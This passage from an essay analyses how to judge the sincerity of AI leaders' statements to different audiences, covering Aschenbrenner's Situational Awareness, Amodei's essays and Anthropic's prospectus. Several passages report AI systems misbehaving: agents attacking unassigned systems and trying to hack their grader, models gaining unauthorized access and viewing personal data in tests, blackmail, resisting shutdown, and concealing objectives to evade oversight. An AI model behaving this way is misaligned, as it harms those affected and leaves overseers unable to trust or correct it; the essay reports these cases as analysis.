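| A lead of a few years would be decisive even against nuclear forces | Justifies putting AI ahead of other defense programs | Hardly anyone |
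| No chief executive should command superintelligence | Justifies a government chain of command | Anyone who distrusts the labs |
| A long lead over China leaves time for safety work | Answers colleagues who fear an accident | AI researchers who might otherwise oppose a race |
| Superintelligence will arrive by about 2030 | Makes the matter urgent | Investors, researchers and journalists |

The second claim is the best evidence that he had security officials in mind, because an AI researcher doesn't need to know how swarms of mouse-sized drones might find and disable an enemy's nuclear missiles.

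But several details suggest that the intended readers work in AI rather than in Washington. The people whom Aschenbrenner thanks by name are mostly AI researchers, and he dedicates the series to one of them, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He tells readers that a SCIF, a room for handling classified information, is pronounced "skiff", which security officials would already know. In the same chapter he mentions "Chinchilla scaling laws", a result about how large a model to train with a given amount of computing power, without explaining them. He stresses that he believes in the private sector and changed his mind about government only after joining an AI lab. He ends the chapter on the government project with "See you in the desert, friends", a reference to Los Alamos, and reassures readers that life in a secure facility won't be so bad. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, he writes that the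 people trying to hold things together are "you and your buddies and their buddies."

So he seems to have had at least two audiences. He wants officials to start the project, and he wants the few hundred researchers who would have to staff it to accept that it is coming. The series also reached people who write about security. Two months later, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) disputed its assumptions in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. But this is only weak evidence that he meant the series for such readers.

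A second audience changes how much some of his claims reveal about his beliefs. Officials may enjoy reading that AI labs are careless, but his former colleagues in those labs won't, and the reverse is true of his claim that Washington is "infamously dysfunctional". As in Farrell and Gibbons's model of a speaker with two audiences, each group gives him a reason not to flatter the other too much, so both criticisms deserve a little extra weight as evidence of what he thinks. Neither group gives him much reason to tone down his forecast of superintelligence by 2030, because it makes both groups' work more important. Investors in his fund would like it too. He may well believe the forecast, but its inclusion in this series is only weak evidence that he does.

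### Does describing a security threat create one?

Aschenbrenner writes twice that his main claim about the project is descriptive, and that the government will step in whether or not anyone likes it. But in the same chapter he calls the project the only sane option and adds that if it is inevitable, "earlier seems better." The chapter is therefore both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast strengthens the recommendation, because if a government project is certain, there is no point in opposing it, and the only thing left to discuss is how to run it well.

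Gideon Futerman, a critic of the series who favors international restraint, argued soon after it appeared that the description itself has political effects. He relied on the theory of securitization that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. In this theory, securitization happens when someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something an audience values, and the audience accepts this. Measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as detention without trial, then come to seem legitimate or even necessary.

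Which issues get this treatment depends on more than the facts. In Futerman's example, a country builds a coal plant near its border, and the smoke kills ten of its neighbor's citizens every year. Nobody would expect the neighbor to bomb the plant. But if the first country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option.

It also matters whose survival is said to be at stake. Futerman drew on a 2023 dissertation by Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to make governments treat something, such as nuclear weapons or the ozone hole, as a threat to all of humanity. Sears found that these attempts tended to fail when the great powers came to see the issue as a matter of national survival instead. After the Second World War, for example, plans for international control of atomic energy gave way to an arms race.

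Futerman says *Situational Awareness* firmly frames AI as a national issue rather than one for all humanity. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", he found only one that clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity, and three that referred to a race with China. He argues that a project costing trillions would probably never start unless people like Aschenbrenner persuaded governments that national survival depended on it. On this view, Aschenbrenner is helping to cause what he says he is only predicting, which makes a treaty or a moratorium harder to reach.

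Futerman is right that a forecast like this can influence events, and Aschenbrenner's "earlier seems better" shows that he wanted to influence them. But Futerman overstates when he says that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a single phrase. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner explains why he doubts that a safety treaty would hold: either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it, and each would fear that the other was about to. His argument is short and may be wrong.

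The best reply to Futerman is that Aschenbrenner may believe what he wrote. Someone who sincerely and loudly warns that a bank is about to fail may start the run that ruins it. Futerman criticizes the effects of the series, and even if he is right about all of them, that doesn't show that Aschenbrenner privately sees the danger differently. Futerman seems to accept this, since he describes Aschenbrenner as moved by a belief that American values must win, and not by pure nationalism.

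The word counts are good evidence about the intended audience but poor evidence about the author's beliefs. A writer who wanted the Pentagon to act would probably have written "national security" far more often than "humanity", whether they cared most about humanity as a whole or only about the United States.

There is some weak evidence that Aschenbrenner was sincere. In the last chapter, he calls his scenario the single most likely one and warns that he has almost certainly gotten important parts wrong. He also predicted a joint government venture on a podcast that month, in a passage that *Control Plane* quotes. And he admits that he isn't confident a government project would handle the safety problems competently, which he would have little reason to do if his only aim were to sell the project to the government. He probably does expect the government to take over. It is harder to tell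 from the series whether he wants this mainly because he fears China or mainly because he fears that humans will lose control of AI, since he could use the threat from China to persuade officials even if losing control of AI worried him more.

### Specialists, the public and job candidates

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025 in two versions, one for the public and one for experts. In *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the center recommends the expert version to policy professionals and says that it covers the same topics in more depth, along with some others. By that account, both versions carry the same message. An analyst should still compare them. If the public version stated a claim confidently and the expert version attached conditions to it, the claim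 with conditions would probably be closer to what the authors believe.

The central argument also seems built for readers with different fears. A country that builds superintelligence could overpower its rivals if it keeps control of it, and would endanger everyone if it doesn't. Rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, so the authors propose a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, modeled on the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. An official who worries only about China can accept this argument, and so can a researcher who worries only about runaway AI, so readers can't tell from it which danger the authors consider more likely.

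Some authors discuss their audience openly. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei explains why he and Anthropic had said so little about those benefits before. He gives four reasons:

- Market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people can still do a lot to change the risks, so talking about risks achieves more.
- An AI company that praises AI can sound like a propagandist.
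- He dislikes grandiose talk from people who seem to think it is their mission to lead humanity to salvation.
- Talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes people take the subject less seriously.

The second and fourth reasons, and partly the third, are about how readers would react. Amodei was therefore choosing what to stress with an audience in mind, and he said so. If the later essay is sincere, an analyst who took his earlier silence about benefits to mean that he expected few would have been badly wrong. Amodei adds that he will probably go on talking mostly about risks, so his later emphasis on danger isn't good evidence that he has become more pessimistic.

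Employees are easy to overlook as an audience because authors seldom address them by name. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes using new recruits to spread Anthropic's practices. When someone joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

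This is Amodei's own account of his success, and he gives no figures for it. But it does show that he considers job candidates worth persuading. They can deny a rival their labor, a power that lawmakers lack. When an AI company publishes a safety commitment, an analyst should therefore consider whether it would help with hiring. A company that didn't much care about safety might make the commitment for that reason alone, so it is weaker evidence of belief than it first appears. However, employees can see whether the company keeps its word, and can leave and say why if it doesn't, so a promise they can check is more credible than a general expression of concern.

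### What two essays by chief executives can show

Barkett wanted to know what the rhetoric of AI companies has in common. He compared *Machines of Loving Grace* with Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which had appeared a few weeks earlier. He used critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that examines what a writer includes, leaves out and takes for granted, and how this relates to the writer's position in society. He first studied how each essay works by itself, then looked for features they share. He chose essays of the same type and period, by the heads of competing firms, so that differences of genre and date wouldn't confuse the comparison.

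The four shared moves are easier to recognize with examples.

Barkett uses the term "self-exemption" for writers who disown prophecy while engaging in it. Amodei criticizes grandiosity, then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Altman does it in one sentence, admitting that the story won't be entirely positive.

Altman presents AI as the next step in history, after the Stone Age, farming and industry, and calls it the "Intelligence Age". He sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked". Amodei suggests that AI would bring humanity more quickly to where it was already heading.

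Altman concedes that AI will change jobs, then immediately points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei says little about Anthropic, but he makes it seem indispensable by describing a future that somebody has to build. His "we" can mean either humanity or his company.

The two rivals had good reasons to sound different, but they built their essays the same way, so Barkett concludes that their position explains the moves as well as their strategy does. Anyone running a leading AI company, with a great deal of money at stake and little regulation, would feel a pull toward this kind of story. Barkett says explicitly that Amodei's self-exemption is not evidence of bad faith.

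If that is right, an analyst who finds all four moves in a new essay learns something about the author's job but almost nothing about their beliefs.

A study of two texts can show that the moves exist and aren't one man's habit, but not how common they are or what causes them. Barkett admits that imitation and shared market pressure may be part of the explanation, and that he has no evidence of how readers responded. He also has no comparison case, such as an essay without the moves by the head of a similar company. He says this absence is informative because no other firm is in quite the same position, but a missing comparison can't support a claim about causes.

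*Situational Awareness* offers a rough comparison, because Aschenbrenner didn't run an AI lab when he published it. He too calls the outcome inevitable, says he wishes things were otherwise, and admits dangers that he then describes as manageable. So at least some of these moves don't depend on running an AI company, and may be ordinary features of writing that tries to win people over to a dramatic future. To separate the effect of the job from that of the genre, someone would have to compare many essays, including some by campaigners and academics, and preferably some that the same people wrote before and after taking charge of a company.

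### The main error: treating an audience as proof of insincerity

When a paper's arguments closely suit its intended readers, that is only weak evidence that the author doesn't mean them, because nearly everyone who writes for the public thinks about who will read their work. Suppose that 95 percent of sincere authors and all insincere ones fit their arguments to their readers. An analyst who notices the fit should then lower the estimated chance that an author is sincere from 50 percent to 49.

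The mistake often comes from confusing weak evidence for a belief with evidence against it. The executive's claim to investors made the analyst only slightly more confident that the executive believed it. The investors' enthusiasm gave her another reason to make the claim, though it was no reason for her to disbelieve it.

An analyst can explain any passage as an appeal to some audience. Aschenbrenner could be said to stress China to win over the Pentagon, or safety to win over his former colleagues. Someone who reasons this way will treat every statement as insincere. One safeguard is to write down in advance what the author would have told these readers if he believed the claim, and what he would have told them if he didn't. If the two lists are the same, the passage can't show whether he believes it.

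A reader can identify an essay's audience and still take the author at their word. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Amodei wrote his January 2026 essay for people who knew the basics, hadn't thought much about the subject and would listen to him because of who he was. Mowshowitz also found the essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said and done before.

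## Compare what the same author tells different readers

A letter to investors shows little about what an executive believes, but an analyst can learn more by comparing it with what the executive has told a trade union, a Senate committee and a room of engineers. The differences probably have something to do with the audiences, and the claims that stay the same are more likely to be what the executive thinks, unless they would please everybody.

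### Building the table

The analyst lists claims down the side of a table, heads each column with an audience, a speaker and a date, and fills each cell with a quotation or close paraphrase. The claims have to be narrow enough for two statements to conflict, such as "this company will slow down even if its rivals don't," which could turn out true or false. "AI is dangerous" is too broad, because hardly anyone denies it. If a cell is empty, the analyst notes whether the author had any reason to raise the subject there, since leaving bioweapons out of a speech on taxes isn't significant.

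Each difference between cells then gets one of four marks.

| Mark | When to use it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The statements can't both be true, even after checking that the words mean the same thing in each | The author doesn't believe at least one of them |
| Change of emphasis | The author could sign both statements on the same day | Tailoring, with no sign of what the author doubts |
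| Silence | The subject came up naturally and the author avoided it | Little, unless the author had a duty to speak |
| Change of mind | The later statement differs, and the author or events supply a reason | A new belief, if the author now tells everyone the same thing |

A change of mind is easy to confuse with tailoring, and the best test is to read what the author wrote later. An author who has changed their mind should make the new claim to every audience from then on, while one who was tailoring will go back to the old claim when writing for the first audience again.

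The analyst also asks which answer each audience would have liked. A statement that disappointed its audience is stronger evidence of the author's beliefs than one that pleased them, for the same reason that a damaging admission is.

### Anthropic in front of four audiences

Between March 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic's leaders addressed foreign policy experts, the general public, investors and lawmakers on much the same subjects. Amodei's talk to the foreign policy experts is available in full as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). In June 2026, his colleagues Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, a co-founder, warned about AI that builds its own successors in a post that Fortune (2026) covered. That September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. The company filed its prospectus, *Form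 S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, and in November Amodei published Part 2 of his essay, which outlines a law.

The table omits the June post because Amodei didn't write it. It includes the prospectus, which he didn't draft alone, because a chief executive has to sign one. The table's description of the prospectus is based partly on press reports and partly on *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing.

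| Claim | Foreign policy experts, March 2025 | General readers, September 2026 | Investors, October 2026 | Lawmakers, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could destroy humanity or come close | AI acting on its own could threaten "all of humanity", though this is still "speculative" | A swarm of misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage, perhaps taking over the internet in 6 to 12 months | Advanced AI may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if misused or very autonomous | The right choices can make the risks "very small" |
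| AI will build better AI | Barely discussed, but AI will write nearly all code within a year | It has started, and companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all" | Progress could outrun the company's safeguards; Mowshowitz says the business plan depends on it | A law should set speed limits that prevent the full version |
| Anthropic will slow down alone | It once held back a model for about six months | It will admit outside evaluators alone, but slowing down needs other companies | The same, according to Mowshowitz | It rejects a pause but has taken first steps toward the proposed rules |
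| The US should deal with China | Keep advanced chips from China; expect little from talks, except on narrow safety measures | Democracies should try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, if they can verify compliance | Authoritarian governments could use AI for surveillance | Coordinate on safety and keep the export controls |

### Extinction

Read phrase by phrase, the prospectus looks like the most alarmed of the four texts. But *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the passage as a discussion of concerns that AI could threaten humanity without enough safeguards and oversight. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledges such concern "within our organization", so the company reports concern among its staff without quite saying that it shares it.

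Amodei has been more definite elsewhere, putting the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. The prospectus's "could" is consistent with that estimate, but also with a probability of one in a million.

In November, Amodei wrote that it was a mistake to think of building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what people do. He could believe this and still stand by his own number, though it may look like a retreat. He might think, for example, that there is an 80 percent chance that companies and governments choose well, and that the risk is 1 percent if they do and 70 percent if they don't. His overall estimate would then be about 15 percent, and he could still truthfully say that the right choices make the danger very small. The difference is therefore one of emphasis, and it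 suits an audience of lawmakers, who are unlikely to pass a law unless they think it will help.

### AI that builds AI

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. He didn't say that AI might then take over building AI. Nobody asked him to, and most of the questions were about jobs, China and national security, so his silence reveals very little.

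Amodei's code forecast reveals more about his beliefs because anyone could check it within months. He must have known that they would, so he probably believed it. Fortune reported that by June 2026, Favaro and Clark said Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged at Anthropic, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Amodei was therefore roughly right about the direction but too early on the date, at least for his own company.

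By September, Amodei was treating self-improving AI as a present danger. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. In November he wanted a law to prevent full self-improvement. He has in mind a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

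The prospectus is harder to reconcile with what the public read in September, which was that companies should pursue self-improvement very carefully "if at all". According to Mowshowitz, investors read in October that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

Both statements could be sincere, because a company that would lose by holding back alone has good reason to want a rule that holds everyone back. The owner of a fishing boat might tell the bank that the business will fail unless it catches more fish, and also ask the government to set quotas for everyone. Whether the statements conflict also depends on what "closing the loop" means. If it means that AI does most of the research while people stay in charge, Amodei's proposed limit on *full* self-improvement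 might leave the business plan intact. But if it means full self-improvement, he is asking Congress to forbid what he has told investors the company needs.

For now, an analyst should mark the difference as a change of emphasis, though it could turn out to be a contradiction, depending on how the prospectus defines its terms. Either way, the statement to investors is the better guide to what Anthropic will do, because a company has to describe its plans accurately to people buying its shares, while "if at all" doesn't commit anyone to anything. The analyst should expect Anthropic to keep automating its research unless a law stops both Anthropic and its competitors.

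### Slowing down alone

Many readers who fear AI would have welcomed a promise from Anthropic to slow down regardless of what its rivals did, but most investors would have objected to it.

Amodei didn't make that promise in September. Anthropic would take only one of his three steps unilaterally, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. The second step, limits on the rate of progress, needs agreement among companies in democracies. Some of it also needs government support, because competition law restricts what rival firms can agree among themselves and might otherwise forbid it. He added that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety work without developers losing their commercial advantage.

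Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus. A definite plan to delay models while rivals pressed ahead would affect revenue, so Anthropic would have had to disclose it to investors. The absence of such a plan from the prospectus is therefore much stronger evidence than an omission from an essay. Together, the prospectus and the September essay make it very likely that in the fall of 2026 Anthropic had no plan to slow down substantially by itself.

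The later statements go slightly further. In November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that the company had voluntarily begun to follow parts of his proposed law. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. According to CEO Interviews' *The making of Anthropic*, he said at the company's stock market listing on November 19 that it would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and wouldn't yield to business or political pressure on safety. "Pace" could mean months of delay or a few extra days of testing, so the remark shouldn't change the estimate much.

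Amodei says in the essays that he has changed his mind about a slowdown. He writes that one made little sense in 2023 because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying them for alignment problems to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now says an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is his later account of what he thought, so an analyst would need statements from 2023 to confirm it. But he gave a reason for the change, and he has repeated the new view to lawmakers and at a stock exchange, as someone who had really changed his mind would.

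### China

At first sight, Amodei seems to have softened on China. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that chip export controls were the most important policy for American national security in any field. He said that whoever established dominance in AI would have "military and economic dominance everywhere", and that he was "not especially optimistic" about talks. By September 2026, his three steps included coordination with authoritarian governments.

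But in the same talk he had named a condition. He thought the two countries might agree on something narrow about AI acting against human interests, and said more would be possible "if strong evidence came that this was imminent". In September Amodei described what he took to be such evidence. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. So he recommended roughly what he had said he would recommend in those circumstances. An earlier conditional statement is especially useful to an analyst, who can use it to test whether a later change follows from the author's own reasoning.

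His support for export controls in both the March 2025 talk and Part 2 is weaker evidence of his beliefs than it might seem. Foreign policy experts tend to like the controls, lawmakers of both parties have backed them, and they handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He would have had good reason to support them before both audiences even if he had doubts. The same goes for *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), in which he strongly agrees with Vice President JD Vance about spreading the benefits of AI.

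The March talk also contains a clear case of renaming. Amodei said the government's AI Safety Institute was "probably misnamed" because its work was really about national security risks. He wanted his audience of foreign policy experts to support the institute's tests, and "safety" might have suggested content moderation to them. But he also told them that AI would become better than almost all humans at almost everything, and that Anthropic was thinking about giving its models a button to quit unpleasant jobs, in case they have experiences that matter. He admitted that the button idea would make him sound "completely insane", so he would have left it out if he had only wanted to impress them.

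### What legal liability does to a prospectus

Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement (the filing that contains the prospectus) misstates something important or omits a fact they needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the executives who sign and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care.

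The website The State of AI argues that Anthropic's warnings carry new weight in a prospectus, where a risk factor is a legal representation to people deciding whether to invest. For five years before that, by the site's account, talk of existential risk did the company little harm and helped set it apart from OpenAI.

That is half right, because the law makes it dangerous to omit or deny a risk but not to exaggerate one. A shareholder who has lost money can't easily complain that the company warned too much, and the warnings help the company defend itself in court. So lawyers include every risk they can think of, from software that kills people to the departure of key staff.

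By the time Anthropic filed, it could hardly have left out extinction. Its chief executive had put a number on the danger, and one of its researchers had resigned with a public warning. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published in September after the resignation, had already sketched how the lawyers might word the risk. If a company whose leaders believed in the danger would include the warning with probability 0.99, and one in the same position whose leaders privately didn't would include it with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. An analyst who began 50 percent confident that the leaders believed in the danger should move to about 55 percent.

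Liability has the opposite effect on reassurance, so reassurances in a prospectus are usually more informative than warnings. If three in ten companies that trusted their safeguards would promise investors that the safeguards work, but only one in twenty of those with doubts would do so, the ratio is 6, and the estimated probability that a company making the promise trusts its safeguards rises to 86 percent.

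For example, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. The company added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. A plaintiff's lawyer could compare that statement with the company's internal records, so the people who approved it probably believed it.

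The law also explains why the incidents are included, because companies can get into trouble for describing a risk as something that might happen when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors go ahead with a suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, partly on that ground.

In a 2015 case involving the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court decided that a sincere opinion doesn't break this law merely by turning out wrong. But a company can be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts that undermined the basis for it. A specific "we believe" statement is therefore better evidence of a company's views in a prospectus than in a speech. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's belief that AI companies "must invest in safety and alignment", which is too vague for anyone to show that it was insincere or misleading.

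The number of pages a company spends on risk is also a poor measure of its sincerity. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing (28 percent) and 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages (about 15 percent at most). But many of Anthropic's 93 pages deal with computing costs, opposition to data centers, dependence on a few large customers and the company's unusual structure.

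This kind of language has spread quickly among ordinary companies. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies filed with the US securities regulator across five years. The share of companies mentioning AI risks rose from 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024. They mostly wrote about legal and competitive risks, though cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI came up more often over time. Many disclosures were generic or gave little detail about the company's response.

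The number of executives worried about AI probably didn't grow tenfold in four years. Some had become worried, and many more had started using AI and so had something to disclose. But lawyers also read one another's filings, and leaving out a risk looks careless once competitors mention it. The study measures what companies wrote, so it can't separate these causes. An analyst should therefore ignore the mere mention of a risk and look for details that only that company could have supplied.

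### Did Anthropic play the danger down?

Journalists found the prospectus extraordinary. Mills calls its risk factors "unusually candid" and the wildest in the history of share offerings. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register's report, which began with models that could blackmail people and resist shutdown.

Mowshowitz had nearly the opposite impression. He writes that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, that Anthropic treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones, and that it is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thinks the company also plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety, because it wants to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company. His criticism isn't reflexive, since a day earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) had credited the company with doing things he greatly appreciates,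 sometimes "at substantial cost".

The journalists and Mowshowitz disagree mainly because the journalists compare the prospectus with other companies' filings, hardly any of which mention the end of humanity, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. Anyone trying to work out what those leaders believe needs his comparison, and on extinction his argument is stronger. Amodei has given a figure of 10 to 25 percent, but the prospectus describes a possibility that people in the organization are concerned about.

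This doesn't show that Amodei is privately calmer than he sounds in public. Risk factors rarely give probabilities, and lawyers would have toned down the views of even the most frightened executive. An analyst who treated the tailoring Mowshowitz found as an admission of Amodei's real views would be reading too much into it.

The journalists are right about some less quotable passages. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, counts nine risk factors about safety, six of them about AI itself. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It added that models increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. These warnings describe how Anthropic's own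 methods might fail, so a lawyer copying from other filings would not have produced them. They are good evidence that people at Anthropic worry about oversight, and they match what Amodei wrote in September about losing the ability to understand such systems.

Even so, a warning about AI is an unusual admission, because it also tells investors how powerful the product will be. In *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (2026), the blogger John Gruber quotes a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, in which Anthropic bets that AI will change the economy more than industrialization, electricity and the internet did. He thinks the offering makes sense only to someone who expects the company to win a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, since Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. But a buyer hoping for something like superintelligence would find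 the risk factors encouraging. The passages about failing oversight do little or nothing to advertise the product, which is another reason to trust them more than the sentence about humanity.

### OpenAI and the need for quotations

In 2024 the researcher Ozzie Gooen listed messages from OpenAI that he thought were hard to reconcile, and was criticized for giving too few quotations. Quotations matter because a paraphrase can easily create a contradiction. "AI will transform everything" and "AI will change less than people think" can't both be true, but the speaker may have meant the next thirty years in the first case and the next three in the second.

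Altman has described the dangers of AI differently to different audiences. In a February 2015 blog post, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read that line back to him and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Pressed later on his worst fears, he said that the industry could cause significant harm to the world. Two weeks after the hearing, he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

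He is unlikely to have changed his mind twice in two weeks. The statement mentions extinction, but he didn't bring it up at the hearing. That omission is fairly telling, because a senator had raised the subject and offered him an easy way to avoid it, which he took. He didn't contradict himself, since he never told the senators that extinction was impossible.

At the same hearing, Altman proposed an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. In May 2025, Ted Cruz, the chairman of another Senate committee, asked him what a heavy-handed system of prior approval on the European model would do to America's position, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". He may have reversed his position, or he may not regard his own scheme as heavy-handed, which was Cruz's wording. In the two years between the hearings, a new administration that disliked AI regulation had taken office, and OpenAI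 had become a much larger business. These statements alone can't show whether Altman's beliefs changed or just his audience. It would help to know what he told supporters of licensing in 2025.

### Comparing the wrong things

People often mistake differences between statements made years apart, such as those in Altman's two hearings, for tailoring to the audience. AI has changed so much since 2023 that an author who still said exactly the same things would deserve more suspicion than one who didn't. Texts a few weeks apart give the clearest comparisons, so Amodei's September essay and the October prospectus make a much better pair than either does with the March 2025 talk.

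An analyst can just as easily mistake an organization for one person. Fortune describes Favaro and Clark as urging an industry-wide pause in June 2026, and Amodei rejected pausing that November. This doesn't show that Anthropic contradicted itself, because co-founders like Clark and Amodei can disagree. "Pause" may also be the magazine's word for something closer to the coordinated slowdown that Amodei wants. To establish a contradiction, an analyst would need Clark's own words from both June and November.

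A document can also change over time. Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus in September, the company filed it publicly on October 26, and it filed an amended version on November 2. Anyone quoting the prospectus should say which version they used, because readers would want to know if a warning was added or removed between versions.

Repetition can also mislead. Ortutay found a letter in the prospectus in which Anthropic's founders say that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself", and that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good. In Part 2, Amodei wrote that AI would capture "the incredible power of cognition" and so bring great good and great harm. These passages probably count as a single statement, like one approved sentence pasted into ten investor letters.

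## Find what was left out and what was asked for only because it seemed achievable

Comparing what an author tells different audiences can't reveal a belief she keeps from all of them. Suppose an executive thinks AI development should stop but tells investors, lawmakers and engineers that it should be licensed. The analyst's table will have the same answer in every column. To find what she wants, the analyst has to look for gaps in her plan and for places where she admits she would prefer something else.

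### The procedure

1. Write down the plan's premises: what the author expects AI to do, how soon, and what could go wrong.
2. Before rereading the recommendations, list what anyone with those premises would need to discuss. It helps to borrow items from other plans with similar premises, because an analyst working alone tends to list their own worries.
3. Mark the items that are missing, after checking footnotes, supplements and anything the author published alongside the plan.
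4. Beside each missing item, write at least two explanations, including an innocent one.
5. Search the author's other writing, interviews and online comments for statements about what would be ideal. Good phrases to search for are "in an ideal world", "if it were up to me", "first step", "not enough" and "feasible".
6. For each request, record what the author would ask for if any law could pass. If the author has never said, leave the space empty.

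The last two steps are meant to find second-best proposals. Someone who wants a speed limit of 30 but asks for 40, because the council would reject 30, is making a second-best proposal. Someone who asks for 40 because nobody yet knows whether 30 would prevent more accidents is taking a first step. The two are easy to confuse because both people ask for 40 this year and may ask for 30 next year.

### What *Policy on the AI Exponential* leaves out

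Amodei's June 2026 essay is a good text to practice on because he states his premises plainly. He thinks another year or two of current trends will probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects that biological risks may come soon and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may follow soon after. He also thinks a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

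The table compares what a reader might expect from those premises with what he wrote.

| Expected topic | What the essay contains |
|---|---|
| Limits on training dangerous models | A government power to block deployment, but no limits on training |
| AI that a company uses internally to build better AI | Outside tests for this ability, but no rule specifically about internal use |
| A deal with China | A coalition of democracies that other countries could join later, and tighter chip controls |
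| What to do if AI threatens humanity itself | "More aggressive regulatory measures", which he doesn't describe |
| What Anthropic would give up | Money to back its proposals, and a pledge to cover increases in electricity prices |
| Income for people whose jobs disappear | Wage insurance, and possibly a universal basic income paid for by taxes |

The most surprising omission is limits on training. A model that is good at AI research could be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it, so a power over deployment might come too late. Amodei may have thought that limits on training were premature, and he does write, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." He may also have thought that Congress would reject them, or that they would cost Anthropic too much.

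By November he was asking for speed limits on AI that builds AI, which he hadn't been ready to do in June. By his own account AI progress sped up sharply over the summer, which would be a good reason to change his mind. So his later request doesn't show that he already wanted the limits in June and held back.

### Two explanations for asking only for transparency

Amodei is more helpful about the years before 2026, when Anthropic mostly asked for transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on how AI was affecting jobs. He gives two explanations for those modest requests.

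One limit on what a plan asks for is political. Amodei writes that the measures were "not enough" but felt like all that was possible. AI at the time looked to policymakers something like the latest consumer app, so it was hard to persuade them to do much about it.

The other is that nobody knew enough to write a stricter law. Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or even threaten humanity, but it didn't know exactly how these dangers would appear or how to test for them. Amodei writes that transparency was therefore "the right approach at that time". He adds in a footnote that Anthropic had run into the same problem with its own safety policy. When a company fixes its requirements in advance, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest dangers aren't covered.

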